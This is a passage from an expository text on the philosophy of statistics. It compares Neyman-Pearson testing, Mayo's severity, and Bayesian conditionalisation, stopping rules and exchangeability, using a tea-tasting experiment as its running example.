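Lehmann compares Neyman with the philosopher Karl Popper, who also denied that induction exists. Popper's first book came out in 1934, a year after Neyman and Pearson's paper. Both men replaced inductive reasoning with the deductive testing of hypotheses, apparently without influencing each other, and Lehmann found no reference to Popper in Neyman's writings. They disagreed about what the outcome of a test means. For Popper, a failed test falsifies a hypothesis, and a passed test corroborates it without ever establishing it. In a 1950 textbook, Neyman wrote that accepting a hypothesis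 "means only to decide to take action A rather than action B", so one could accept a hypothesis without believing it.

Neyman did not always write this way about his own research. Lehmann quotes a 1961 paper that Neyman co-wrote on whether clusters of galaxies are stable. The paper reports "strong evidence" that at least some clusters are unstable, and puts the chance of error in asserting this at less than one in a hundred. It adds that without certain outlying galaxies there is no such evidence, and the chance of error may be as large as three in four. Lehmann concludes that Neyman had carried his argument too far, because it contradicted his own practice as a statistician.

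One reply is that "strong evidence" was shorthand for a decision. Neyman (1976) gives this some support in *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses and Their Use in Studies of Natural Phenomena*. Discussing an experiment on home ownership, he said that he used "decision" and "conclusion" interchangeably, and he described a conclusion as a decision to act on an assumption. But the reply does not fit the galaxy paper very well. The paper distinguishes strong evidence from none and gives a figure for each, which is more than a rule for choosing between two actions provides. It is also hard to think of an action that depended on the stability of a distant cluster.

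Neyman also used error rates to interpret results he already had. In the 1956 reply to Fisher he said that power is useful for deciding whether a test's failure to reject a hypothesis amounts to any sort of "confirmation". He had in mind fertiliser field trials. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended designs with three replicates or fewer, and when a test found no significant interaction between two fertilisers, they proceeded as if there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with only three replicates such trials could be seriously misleading far more often than the significance level suggested. The five-cup tea test has the same weakness. Even a student with a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup usually fails it, so a score of four out of five would be very little reason to think she was guessing.

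### Two observations on an interval

Suppose an instrument gives readings uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1 centred on an unknown value θ. We take two independent readings and report the interval between them. The reported interval contains θ if the readings fall on opposite sides of θ. This happens with probability 1/2 whatever θ is, so the procedure has exactly 50% coverage.

Now suppose the readings are 10.1 and 10.8. Two readings on the same side of θ can be at most 1/2 apart. These are 0.7 apart, so θ lies between them. This follows deductively from the model and the data, so it would be perverse to report that we are only 50% confident of it.

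Let r be the distance between the readings, and suppose it is at most 1/2. Given r, the lower reading is uniformly distributed over a range of length 1 − r, since both readings have to fit inside the interval. The pair straddles θ when the lower reading is below θ by less than r. Because r is at most 1/2, this stretch of length r lies wholly inside the range, so the coverage given r is r/(1 − r).

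| Distance between the readings | Coverage among pairs that far apart |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |

A quarter of all pairs are more than 1/2 apart, and their intervals always contain θ. The other intervals contain θ a third of the time on average, which brings the overall rate to 50%. If the readings are 10.40 and 10.45, the interval probably misses θ, although the rule that produced it is right half the time.

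The 50% and the figures in the table all follow from the same model, so the model does not determine which of them the person with the readings should use. The common-sense choice is the figure for pairs like theirs. Using that figure is called conditioning, which here means calculating error rates only over samples that share some feature with the one observed.

Fisher's 1935 paper provides a rationale. He described "ancillary statistics", features of the data which by themselves "tell us nothing about the value of the parameter" but which indicate how good our estimate of it is. The distance between the readings is ancillary because its distribution is the same for every θ. Fisher compared ancillary statistics to the size of a sample. Suppose that the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the student tastes five cups or fifteen, and then uses a test with a level of 3.1% for five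 cups or 1.8% for fifteen. Averaged over the coin toss, the level is 2.4%. But if she has tasted fifteen cups, the relevant level is 1.8%, because the five-cup tasting never took place.

Fisher's own example was a study of criminals with a twin of the same sex. Among 13 identical twins of criminals, 10 had also been convicted, against 2 of 17 non-identical twins. He took the totals as given (13 and 17 twins, 12 convicted and 18 not) and considered only the 13 possible tables with those totals. If the two kinds of twin have the same chance of conviction, the relative probabilities of these tables do not depend on what that chance is. The probability of a disproportion at least this large in the same direction is then about 1 in 2,150.

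Conditioning is compatible with Neyman's theory. For the two readings, the interval extending (1 − r)/4 either side of their midpoint has 50% coverage at every distance r between them, and therefore 50% overall. Readings of 10.1 and 10.8 give an interval from 10.375 to 10.525, and readings of 10.40 and 10.45 give one from about 10.19 to 10.66, so the interval is narrow when the readings are informative and wide when they are not. Both procedures have the same coverage and the same average width, 1/3, so anyone who prefers the second must have another reason, presumably that its 50% is still a sensible figure after one has looked at the data.

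We can condition only so far. If we consider only samples identical to ours in every respect, the interval is either always right or always wrong, and we do not know which. Conditioning only on ancillary features avoids this, but sometimes these conflict. Suppose each observation falls into one of four classes with chances (1 − θ)/6, (1 + θ)/6, (2 − θ)/6 and (2 + θ)/6. The number in the first two classes is ancillary, because their combined chance is 1/3 for every θ. The number in the first and fourth is also ancillary, because their combined chance is 1/2. But the joint distribution of the two numbers depends on θ, so the statistician has to choose between them, and the model does not determine the choice.

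### Severity

Mayo, a philosopher, has tried to supply what Neyman declined to, an account of how error rates bear on a particular hypothesis. In Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with given data if two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well.

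Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with a student who gets a very high mark in a difficult exam. One reason to infer that she has mastered the material is that people who draw this inference from such marks are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos think the better reason is about the student herself, who would almost certainly have done worse if she had not mastered the material.

Their main numerical example has 100 independent observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and an unknown mean μ. The sample average then has a standard deviation of 0.2. A test of the hypothesis that μ is at most 12, with a significance level of 2.5%, rejects it when the average exceeds 12.4. Suppose the average is 12.6, so the test rejects the hypothesis. To see how well the data support the stronger claim that μ exceeds 12.2, suppose first that μ is exactly 12.2. An average of 12.6 is then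 two standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a lower average is 0.977. If μ is less than 12.2, this probability is higher. The claim that μ exceeds 12.2 therefore passes with a severity of 0.977. The claim that μ exceeds 12.5 passes with a severity of only 0.69, so the data are poor evidence for it.

The same calculation works when the test does not reject. With an average of 12.3, the claim that μ is no more than 12.1 has a severity of 0.16, because the average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time if μ were 12.1. The data therefore do not warrant the claim.

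In the tea experiment, suppose we claim that the taster's chance of judging a cup correctly exceeds some value. The severity of that claim is the probability that she would have scored worse than she did if her chance were exactly that value.

| Claim | Severity after 5 right out of 5 | Severity after 12 right out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| θ is above 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
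| θ is above 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| θ is above 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Either result would lead the experimenter to reject guessing, but neither is good evidence that she is right three times in four. Severity distinguishes these two claims, while a bare verdict of "reject" does not. It also guards against overrating small effects in large samples. An average 1.96 standard errors above 12 is just significant at any sample size, but the severity of the claim that μ exceeds 12.2 falls from 0.93 with 25 observations to 0.83 with 100 and 0.48 with 400.

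Severity figures can already be obtained from confidence intervals. With an average of 12.6, the one-sided 97.7% confidence interval for μ starts at 12.2, so the severity of "μ exceeds 12.2" is the confidence level of the interval that begins there. Mayo and Spanos acknowledge the connection but object that an interval at one fixed level treats all the values inside it alike. A statistician could meet this objection by reporting intervals at several levels. The distinctive part of severity is the claim that these numbers measure how well the data support a hypothesis.

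### A principle of evidence

Mayo and Cox (2006) state this claim as a principle in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*. Data are strong evidence against a hypothesis if and only if a less discordant result would have been highly probable had the hypothesis been correct. Under a companion principle, a nonsignificant result is evidence that a discrepancy of a given size is absent only if the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the discrepancy existed.

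With the principle added, the experimenter can reason as follows.

1. If the student's chance were 1/2 or less, she would have got fewer than five cups right with probability at least 31/32.
2. She got five right.
3. If a claim agrees with the data, and the data would very probably have agreed with it less well had it been false, then the data are good evidence for the claim.
4. Therefore her answers are good evidence that her chance is above 1/2.

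The first premise is a deduction from the model, and the second is an observation. The third is new. It replaces Neyman's act of will, and it does not follow from the probability calculus. Even with this third premise, we can conclude only that there is good evidence for her ability, so she might still have been guessing.

Mayo and Cox defend the principle by comparing tests with measuring instruments. If several stable, well-calibrated scales show that a person's weight has barely changed, we conclude that the person has gained little or no weight, within the limits of the scales' sensitivity. On their view, this conclusion is justified because the known accuracy of the scales reflects what is happening on this occasion, not because people who rely on good scales seldom go wrong.

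The analogy is persuasive, but it depends on the scales working today as they did when someone calibrated them. Mayo and Spanos recognise this. They reject Popper's view that past tests give no warrant for relying on a hypothesis, and they say that showing a test to have low error rates "itself involves inductive justification". Their argument therefore still relies on an inductive assumption, which is part of the model that supplies the error rates.

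The calculation must also be relevant to the case, as the two readings showed. Mayo and Cox accept this and describe the difficulties of conditioning as "more technical than conceptual". That seems too optimistic. For readings of 10.1 and 10.8, severity gives the right answer if the measure of agreement accounts for the distance between them, since readings that far apart could not have occurred if θ were outside the interval. If the calculation uses only the overall success rate, the answer is 50%. Which measure to use is a question about evidence, and we have to settle it before the principle gives an answer.

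The statistician Christian Robert (2011) raises a different problem in *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos. He notes that the second condition for severity requires a probability for the data "if H were false", which depends on a model of what happens then. Mayo had criticised Bayesians for needing to consider every possible rival to a hypothesis, and Robert thinks the same complaint applies to her. There is a good reply within a statistical model. If the claim that μ exceeds 12.2 is false, μ is 12.2 or less, and the calculation at 12.2 covers all of those values. Mayo and Spanos therefore restrict what a test can show to claims about parameters. The tea test can provide evidence that θ is above 1/2, but not that the student tastes the difference, because she might have seen it in the colour of the tea.

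Robert also objects that the evidence principle relies on the belief that some model is exactly true. Mayo and Cox accept that a small P-value may be due to a faulty assumption, such as independence, rather than a false hypothesis. They think good design and analysis should rule this out, so the principle needs separate support for the model.

A further objection would remain even if the model were perfect. Mayo and Spanos report that the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein have argued that severity conflicts with the probabilities of hypotheses. For example, suppose 1,000 students take the tea test, of whom 990 are guessing and 10 have a 3/4 chance of getting each cup right. About 31 of the guessers and 2 of the skilled students will get all five cups right. For each of these 33 students, the claim that θ is above 1/2 passes with a severity of 0.97, but it is false for the 31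 who were guessing.

Mayo and Spanos reply that severity is meant to describe how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and that the conflict comes from a different criterion. This is consistent, but it does not help an experimenter who picks one of the 33 at random and wants to know what to believe about her. For that, the proportion of skilled students matters more than the severity. Neyman would not have disagreed. In the 1957 article he denied condemning Bayes' formula and said he objected only when an author invented prior probabilities that were not "implied by the problem treated". The problem does imply them for the 1,000 students, but at an ordinary tasting nobody has counted the skilled students, and Neyman refused to make up the number.

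## Bayesian inference as deduction from a prior and a model

Bayesians supply the prior probability that Neyman refused to make up. It is the experimenter's credence, before any tasting, that this student has skill, and it does not come from counting skilled students.

### Bayes' theorem

By definition, the conditional probability of a hypothesis h given data s is P(h | s) = P(h and s)/P(s), if P(s) is not zero. Bayes' theorem follows in three steps.

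1. Multiplying the definition by P(s) gives P(h and s) = P(h | s) P(s).
2. Exchanging h and s gives P(h and s) = P(s | h) P(h).
3. The right-hand sides are therefore equal, and dividing by P(s) gives P(h | s) = P(s | h) P(h)/P(s).

Here P(h) is the prior, P(s | h) the likelihood and P(h | s) the posterior. P(s) is the sum of P(s | h) P(h) over all the hypotheses in the model, so it is not an extra input.

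As before, the experimenter's prior is 1/3 for skill and 2/3 for guessing. For five right answers, skill contributes 1/3 × 243/1024 = 243/3072 to P(s) and guessing contributes 2/3 × 1/32 = 64/3072. P(s) is therefore 307/3072, or about 10%, and the posterior for skill is 243/307, or about 0.79.

Odds make the calculation quicker, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds on skill are 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 7.6 to 1, so the posterior odds are 3.8 to 1. For a student picked at random from the 1,000, ten of whom have skill, the same formula gives a posterior probability of about 7%, which is the proportion of skilled students to expect among those who get every cup right.

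The experimenter could have done all this before pouring any tea, because the prior and the likelihoods determine the probability of each possible score and the posterior given that score.

| Cups right | Probability of the score beforehand | Posterior for skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 23.6% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 23.8% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2.1% | 0.02 |

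The tasting only determines which row applies. If we weight each posterior by the probability of its score, the average is exactly 1/3, the prior. An experimenter therefore cannot consistently expect every possible score to raise their credence in skill.

The prior can also cover every value of θ from 0 to 1. If the experimenter spreads their credence evenly over that range, then after five right answers their credence that θ exceeds some value t is 1 − t⁶. That gives 98% credence that θ is above 1/2 and 95% that it is above 0.61. Neyman's interval for the same answers ran from about 0.55, and he denied that its 95% was the probability that θ lay inside it. The Bayesian's 95% is the probability that θ lies in the stated range, but it depends on the prior. An even spread also gives no credence to θ being exactly 1/2, so on this prior no set of answers could make it credible that she is purely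 guessing.

### Fisher's remark

Fisher saw in 1934 that the Bayesian calculation is deductive, and he counted this against it. In a paper for the Royal Society, Fisher (1934) credited Bayes with first trying to use probability to argue from a sample to its population. But Bayes had to assume that he knew about an imaginary "population of populations" from which the real one was drawn at random. For anyone with that knowledge, Fisher wrote, the problem is "not properly an inductive one at all", because the unknown population is just one case of a general type they already understand. He made the same point in his lecture to the Royal Statistical Society that December, calling the inference "a deduction from the general to the particular".

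The 1,000 students are a population of populations in Fisher's sense, since each student is a source of indefinitely many answers. With a single student there is no such collection, but most modern Bayesians don't need one because they treat the prior as a credence. The posterior of 0.79 is then also a credence rather than a frequency. The prior and the model together determine this credence in the student's skill, given her answers.

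### From the theorem to a change of belief

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which relates credences that a person holds at one time. Before the tasting, P(skill | five right) = 0.79 is the experimenter's credence in skill on the supposition that the taster gets every cup right. Conditionalisation is the rule that, if the taster then does so and the experimenter learns nothing else, the experimenter's actual credence in skill should become 0.79. The theorem does not entail this rule, because the rule relates credences at two different times.

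The best-known argument for conditionalisation uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an experimenter is sure that the student is either guessing or skilled, and has a credence of 2/3 in guessing and 1/2 in skill. They would pay $67 for a ticket worth $100 if she is guessing, and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if she is skilled. They would then have spent $117 and be certain to get back only $100. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms can be made to lose money this way, although Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, gives much of the credit to Bayes himself.

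The philosopher Paul Teller published a similar argument for conditionalisation in 1973 and attributed it to David Lewis. Suppose the experimenter has the credences in the table but announces that, after five right answers, their credence in skill will be only 0.60. A bookmaker who hears this can proceed as follows, with prices rounded to the nearest dollar.

1. Before the tasting, the bookmaker sells the experimenter a ticket for $79 that pays $100 if the student has skill. If she gets any cup wrong, the bookmaker refunds the $79. The price is fair by the experimenter's lights, because P(skill | five right) is 0.79.
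2. The bookmaker also sells them, for $1, a ticket that pays $10 if she gets all five right. That is fair too, because the experimenter gives this a probability of 10%.
3. If she does get all five right, the bookmaker buys back the $79 ticket for $60, a fair price by the credence that the experimenter announced.

If the student gets a cup wrong, the experimenter loses $1. If she gets them all right, the experimenter loses $19 on the skill ticket and gains $9 on the other, a net loss of $10. If the experimenter had announced a credence above 0.79, the bookmaker would have bought the skill ticket first and sold it back later. The experimenter avoids a certain loss only by announcing a credence of 0.79.

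Howson treats the bets as thought experiments for measuring credence. It is therefore not a serious problem that nobody could ever settle a bet on whether her chance is exactly 3/4, since we can imagine a judge who knows the answer and settles it.

He has a more serious objection. The bookmaker must know the experimenter's plan in advance to know which way to bet. Someone who announces no plan, and finds after the tasting that their credence is 0.60, is not open to a Dutch book. The losing bets also combine credences held at two times. If I believe something on Monday and deny it on Tuesday, I have changed my mind without contradicting myself. Similarly, I might believe on Monday that if she gets five cups right, she has skill. When she gets them right on Tuesday, I can give up that conditional instead of concluding that she has skill.

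The experimenter might have good reasons for doing something like this. For example, after the fifth right answer, they might realise that tea looks paler when the milk goes in first. They had not thought of this when they formed their conditional credence of 0.79, so it would be strange to insist that they stick to that credence.

Howson also describes a case in which conditionalising is impossible. Suppose I am certain that 2 + 2 = 4, but I think a demon may later reduce my credence in it to 0.9. Since I am certain now, my credence in 2 + 2 = 4 conditional on the demon's success is also 1. If I later notice that my credence has fallen to 0.9, conditionalising on that fact would require it to be 1. The rule therefore has exceptions, but this is less worrying for statisticians, whose data are rarely about their own states of mind.

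A conditional version of the rule does follow from the probability axioms. After the tasting, the experimenter is certain that she got five right, so their credence in skill must equal their new credence in skill given five right. If that conditional credence is the same as before the tasting, it is 0.79, and so is their credence in skill. The step from the old credences to the new one is therefore deductive given an extra premise about the experimenter, that they have not changed their mind about what five right answers would show.

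### Probability as a logic of consistency

Howson taught at the London School of Economics, in the department that Popper had founded, and unlike most people there he became a Bayesian. His co-author Peter Urbach, in the obituary *Colin Howson (1945-2020)* for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls Howson's account of the probability axioms as laws of consistency "altogether original". Howson said he was only elaborating the ideas of Hume and of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who in the 1920s had described the laws of probability as an extension of formal logic.

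Howson thinks the usual betting arguments emphasize the wrong thing. In his view, credences that break the probability axioms are defective because they are inconsistent, whether or not anyone bets. His own argument has four parts.

1. Your credence in a claim is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which you think that a bet on the claim would favour neither side.
2. Some rules hold for fair prices in general. The price lies between nothing and the whole prize. A certain truth costs the whole prize and a contradiction costs nothing. If a bet is fair to the buyer, it is fair to the seller. And if several fair bets together amount to another bet, that bet is fair as well.
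3. A set of credences is consistent if you can extend it to all other claims without breaking these rules or giving any claim two different prices.
4. It is a theorem that credences are consistent in this sense exactly when they satisfy the probability axioms.

For example, the experimenter's credence is 24% that she will get exactly four cups right and 10% that she will get five. Two tickets, one on each score, together pay out in the same circumstances as a single ticket on "at least four", so the fair price of that single ticket is 34% of the prize. If she prices it at 40%, she has put two prices on the same bet, which Howson compares to calling one statement both true and false.

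The argument depends heavily on the rule that fair bets always combine into fair bets. I might think each of two $50 bets fair but refuse to take both, because losing both would leave me unable to pay the rent. Howson replies that we can judge fairness by something other than what a person can afford, such as the expected gain over many imaginary repetitions. This answers the objection about rent, but someone who still denies the rule has not contradicted themselves in the ordinary sense. Although the rule is very plausible, it is a substantial premise about fairness, and this weakens the comparison with formal logic.

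Romeijn (2009), in *Inductive Logic and Statistics*, explains more directly, without mentioning prices, how Bayesian inference is deductive. An ordinary argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are true. Romeijn replaces the situations with probability functions. If a pear must be red, green or yellow, then every probability function that gives red 1/2 and green 1/3 also gives yellow 1/6. Likewise, every probability function with the experimenter's priors and the model's likelihoods gives skill a probability of 243/307 conditional on five right answers, so the conclusion does not go beyond the premises.

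However, the conclusion is about probability. The premises imply that, given her answers, the probability that she has skill is 0.79, but they don't imply that she has skill. An experimenter who accepts the premises should therefore be 79% confident that she does.

The axioms do not provide the premises. A prior of 1/100 for skill satisfies them as well as one of 1/3 does, and after the same five answers it leads to a posterior of about 7%. Ramsey compared this to formal logic, which "does not criticize premisses". Howson considers it a merit that the axioms leave the premises open. He takes Hume to have shown that a sound inductive inference needs, besides the observations, at least one assumption that favours some of the possibilities over others. Here those assumptions are the prior and the model. On his account there are sound inductive inferences, but logic does not justify their premises.

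Other Bayesians also wanted principles that would settle the priors. Jeffreys, who rejected "the attempt to reduce induction to deduction" in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, looked for such principles. A traditional candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. Howson thinks that this principle is arbitrary and even inconsistent, and the tea example shows why. An even spread of credence over θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is above 1/2. But someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², the student's chance of getting two cups in a row right, so the principle applies equally to θ². An even spread over θ² gives a probability of 3/4 that θ is above 1/2.

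### Savage's grounds and Cox's

The statistician L. J. Savage based the probability axioms on preferences between actions. In a 1954 book he listed conditions that he thought a rational person's preferences would meet. One is that someone who prefers one action to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. He proved that if a person's preferences meet all his conditions, there is exactly one probability function that, together with a measure of how much the person values each outcome, represents those preferences, in the sense that the person always prefers the action with the higher expected value. Ramsey had sketched a similar result decades earlier.

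One of Savage's conditions, the sure-thing principle, is controversial. Under this principle, if two actions have the same consequences whenever some claim is false, a preference between them should depend only on what happens if the claim is true. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people make choices that violate it.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
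| Option B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Option C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Yet the two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option is chosen. Savage's defenders can reply that these people are making a mistake, but they then have to defend the principle as a rule of rational choice, which is more ambitious than Howson's claim about consistency.

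The physicist Richard Cox started from plausibility rather than bets or choices. He assumed that a number can represent the plausibility of a claim, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. The plausibility of "A and B and C" must be the same whether we start by combining A with B or B with C. From this and some technical conditions on how smoothly the numbers vary, Cox derived that plausibilities must obey the rules of probability once we put them on a suitable scale.

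Cox's argument appeals to people who separate beliefs from actions, as Neyman did when he bought insurance for a flight he believed to be safe. But it does not explain what it means for a belief to have a plausibility of 0.79. Savage's theory explains this through the choices that a person holding the belief would make.

Both approaches assume that exact numbers can represent the person's credences. But an experimenter may be able to say only that the probability of skill is between 1/4 and 1/2. The theorem then also gives a range for the posterior, from 0.72 to 0.88 after five right answers. Howson describes rules for such ranges that the statistician C. A. B. Smith worked out in 1961, and accepts that ranges are closer to people's actual beliefs. He defends exact numbers as a useful simplification, like the sharp boundaries that formal logic gives to vague words.

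### Giving the model probability 1

The priors of 1/3 and 2/3 add to 1, which leaves no credence for a student whose chance is 0.6, or one who sees the colour of the tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a Bayesian must therefore be certain, before seeing any data, that the truth is in the model.

Conditionalisation cannot correct this, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero. Suppose a student answers twenty cups and gets every one wrong. This is overwhelming evidence that she can taste the difference and has the two tastes the wrong way round. But the model allows only guessing or a 3/4 chance of a correct answer, and wrong answers are more probable under guessing, so the correctly calculated posterior for guessing is more than 99.9999%.

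The encyclopedia also describes a related puzzle that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982. A weather forecaster who follows Bayesian rules must be certain that, in the long run, rain will fall on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Sensible forecasters are not certain of this, because they know their meteorological model might be wrong.

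The experimenter can reserve some credence for a specific possibility outside the model, but doing so creates a larger model. Suppose the experimenter gives credence 0.1 to the possibility that the taster can see the colour of the tea and will therefore get every cup right, and divides the other 0.9 between skill and guessing as before. After five right answers, credence in the original model falls to 0.47, and credence in skill is 0.37 instead of 0.79. The new model has three hypotheses, whose probabilities again add up to 1. The experimenter cannot do the same for an unspecified "something else", because nobody can calculate how probable five right answers would be in that case.

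A better reply is to treat the premises as suppositions. The experimenter then need not believe the model any more than a logician must believe the premises of a valid argument, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the logical approach. Howson similarly compares a Bayesian model to what physicists call a closed system, which nobody thinks is really isolated. This removes the charge of dogmatism, but it changes the meaning of 0.79 to the credence in skill that follows if the model is true. An experimenter who doubts the model cannot simply adopt that credence as their own. Neyman's error rates likewise hold only if the model is true, although he gave the model no probability.

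### Two sampling plans

The schools differ most clearly over the stopping rule, a premise that only the Neyman-Pearson school needs. Suppose the student tastes six cups, and gets the first five right and the last one wrong. One experimenter had decided in advance to pour six cups. Another had decided to stop at the first mistake, or after six cups if she made none. Both experimenters have the same record.

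For the experimenter who fixed the number of cups at six, there are 64 possible sequences of answers, each with probability 1/64 under guessing. Six right answers are the strongest evidence against guessing, followed by the six sequences with exactly one mistake, which all have the same likelihood ratio. To reject guessing on this record of one mistake, a test based on the number of right answers must reject on all seven of these sequences. Its error rate is then 7/64, or 10.9%, so the experimenter does not reject at the 5% level.

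The impatient experimenter can get only seven records, one for a first mistake at each of the six cups and one for no mistakes. Only two include five or more right answers, and each has a probability of 1/64 under guessing. Rejecting guessing when either occurs gives an error rate of 2/64, or 3.1%, so the impatient experimenter rejects guessing.

The plan to stop at the first mistake removes the five other sequences with one mistake from the sample space. The impatient experimenter in effect rejects the hypothesis of guessing if the first five answers are right, as in the five-cup test, so the sixth cup never affects the verdict. The other experimenter could have adopted the same rule in advance, with the same error rate. But when all six cups are certain to be served, it would be odd to treat a mistake on the last cup as less serious than a mistake on the second.

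The Bayesian calculation is the same for both experimenters, because the probability of the record is 1/64 under guessing and 243/4096 under skill, whichever plan they followed. The likelihood ratio is 243/64, the posterior odds on skill are 243 to 128, and the posterior probability of skill is 243/371, or about 0.65. It was 0.79 before the mistake on the sixth cup, which halved the odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third experimenter, who plans to pour six cups but may stop early for a snack. Assume there is a 1/2 chance of stopping after each of the first five cups. If the experimenter pours all six and the record is again five right and one wrong, the error rate is 17/2048, or 0.8%, counting every outcome with at least as high a likelihood ratio. This experimenter also rejects guessing, but only because they might have stopped for a snack. The chance of a snack changes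 the probability of the record by the same factor under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the posterior. It would not cancel if watching a guesser bored the experimenter more and boredom made them hungry. Stopping would then be evidence about the student, and a Bayesian would include it in the likelihoods.

### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two data sets are equivalent as evidence about a group of hypotheses if the probability of one is the same constant multiple of the probability of the other under every hypothesis. Bayesian inference obeys the principle because the constant cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Neyman-Pearson tests violate it because their error rates include the probabilities of data that nobody observed.

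In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued for the likelihood principle from assumptions that many of its opponents accept. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide which of the two sampling plans to use, and record five right and one wrong under either plan.

1. If two outcomes of the same experiment have proportional likelihoods, they are equivalent as evidence. The two plans are now branches of one experiment, so it makes no difference which branch this record came from.
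2. Once we know which plan the coin selected, the plan that it did not select is irrelevant. The record from each branch is therefore equivalent to the same record in an experiment that used only that plan.
3. So the record is the same evidence under both plans.

The second step is the idea behind conditioning, which is why we said a student who tasted fifteen cups should get the error rate for fifteen. Mayo rejects Birnbaum's proof, arguing that the first step uses probabilities calculated over both branches and the second forbids this, so nobody can apply both at once. Other statisticians have since defended versions of the proof, and the dispute continues.

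Bayesians defend the principle by pointing to the cases above. An experimenter's private intentions, or a snack they might have eaten, seem to have nothing to do with whether the student can taste the difference. Defenders of error rates reply that ignoring the plan lets people reach any conclusion they like. For tests, this danger is real. Someone who applies a 5% test after every cup, as if the number of cups had been fixed in advance, and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject guessing for any student. The true rate of errors of the first kind is then 100%, but a Neyman-Pearson analysis can show this only if it takes account of the plan.

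Bayesians with the two-hypothesis model are much better protected. Suppose an experimenter keeps pouring until their credence in skill reaches 0.95. Starting from odds of 1 to 2, this requires a likelihood ratio of at least 38, so every record on which they stop is at least 38 times as probable under skill as under guessing. The probabilities of all these records add up to at most 1 under skill, and therefore to at most 1/38 under guessing. However long the experimenter is willing to continue, they will reach a credence of 0.95 in skill for at most about 2.6% of guessers.

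The protection depends on the prior. With a uniform prior over θ, an experimenter who keeps pouring for a student who is guessing is certain to reach a 95% credence that θ is above 1/2 eventually, although it may take a very long time. A Bayesian who holds that prior will answer that it gives this case, where θ is exactly 1/2, a probability of zero. Neyman would still want to know how often the procedure misleads people about students who are guessing, whether or not anyone believes there are any.

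## Why Bayesian updating alone does not settle predictions

The experimenter may also want to predict whether the student will get the next cup right. Five right answers raised the credence in skill from 1/3 to 0.79, so the probability that she gets a sixth cup right is 0.79 × 3/4 + 0.21 × 1/2, or about 0.70.

Another experimenter can see the same five right answers, obey the probability axioms, conditionalise, and still make a different prediction. Suppose this experimenter gives the same probability to every possible sequence of answers. Six cups allow 64 sequences, and only two begin with five right answers, one ending with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. So the probability of a sixth right answer is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand right answers.

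Someone who spreads their credence evenly over θ from 0 to 1 will be more confident of a sixth right answer after five. On this prior, the probability that the first n answers are all right is the average value of θⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). This is 1/6 for five cups and 1/7 for six, so the probability of a sixth right answer after five is (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7.

A more eccentric experimenter thinks that each right answer makes a mistake more likely on the next cup. If the student got s of the first n cups wrong, this experimenter assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to a right answer on the next. After five right answers, that probability is only 1/7. Multiplying the probabilities of successive answers gives a probability for every sequence, and the results satisfy the probability axioms.

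Expecting a run to end can also be sensible. If an urn holds five red and five white balls, the probability of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the first three draws are red and we don't replace the balls, two of the remaining seven are red, so the probability of another red is 2/7.

Each of these predictions is a valid deduction from its premises. They differ because the premises differ, and neither the axioms nor conditionalisation favours one set over another.

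### Judgements about order

Someone judges a series of trials exchangeable if they think the probability of a sequence of outcomes does not depend on the order of the outcomes. If the student makes one mistake in five cups, for example, the mistake is equally likely to fall on any of them. The judgement does not determine the probability that she makes exactly one mistake.

Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Under the uniform prior, the second answer has a 1/2 probability of being right, which rises to 2/3 if the first is right. The draws from the urn are also exchangeable. The eccentric experimenter's credences are not exchangeable, because they give right, right, wrong a probability of 1/8 and right, wrong, right a probability of 1/6.

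In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a general formula for predictions that follows from exchangeability. Suppose n trials have produced r successes and s failures.

1. After one more trial, the total will be either r + 1 successes or r. Let A and B be the probabilities that the person gave to these two totals before the first trial.
2. All orderings of a given total are equally probable. So a fraction (r + 1)/(n + 1) of the probability A belongs to sequences that end in a success, and a fraction (s + 1)/(n + 1) of B belongs to sequences that end in a failure.
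3. The odds on a success at the next trial are therefore (r + 1)A to (s + 1)B.

| Premises | Observed | A | B | Odds on success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences equally probable | 5 right out of 5 | 1/64 | 6/64 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
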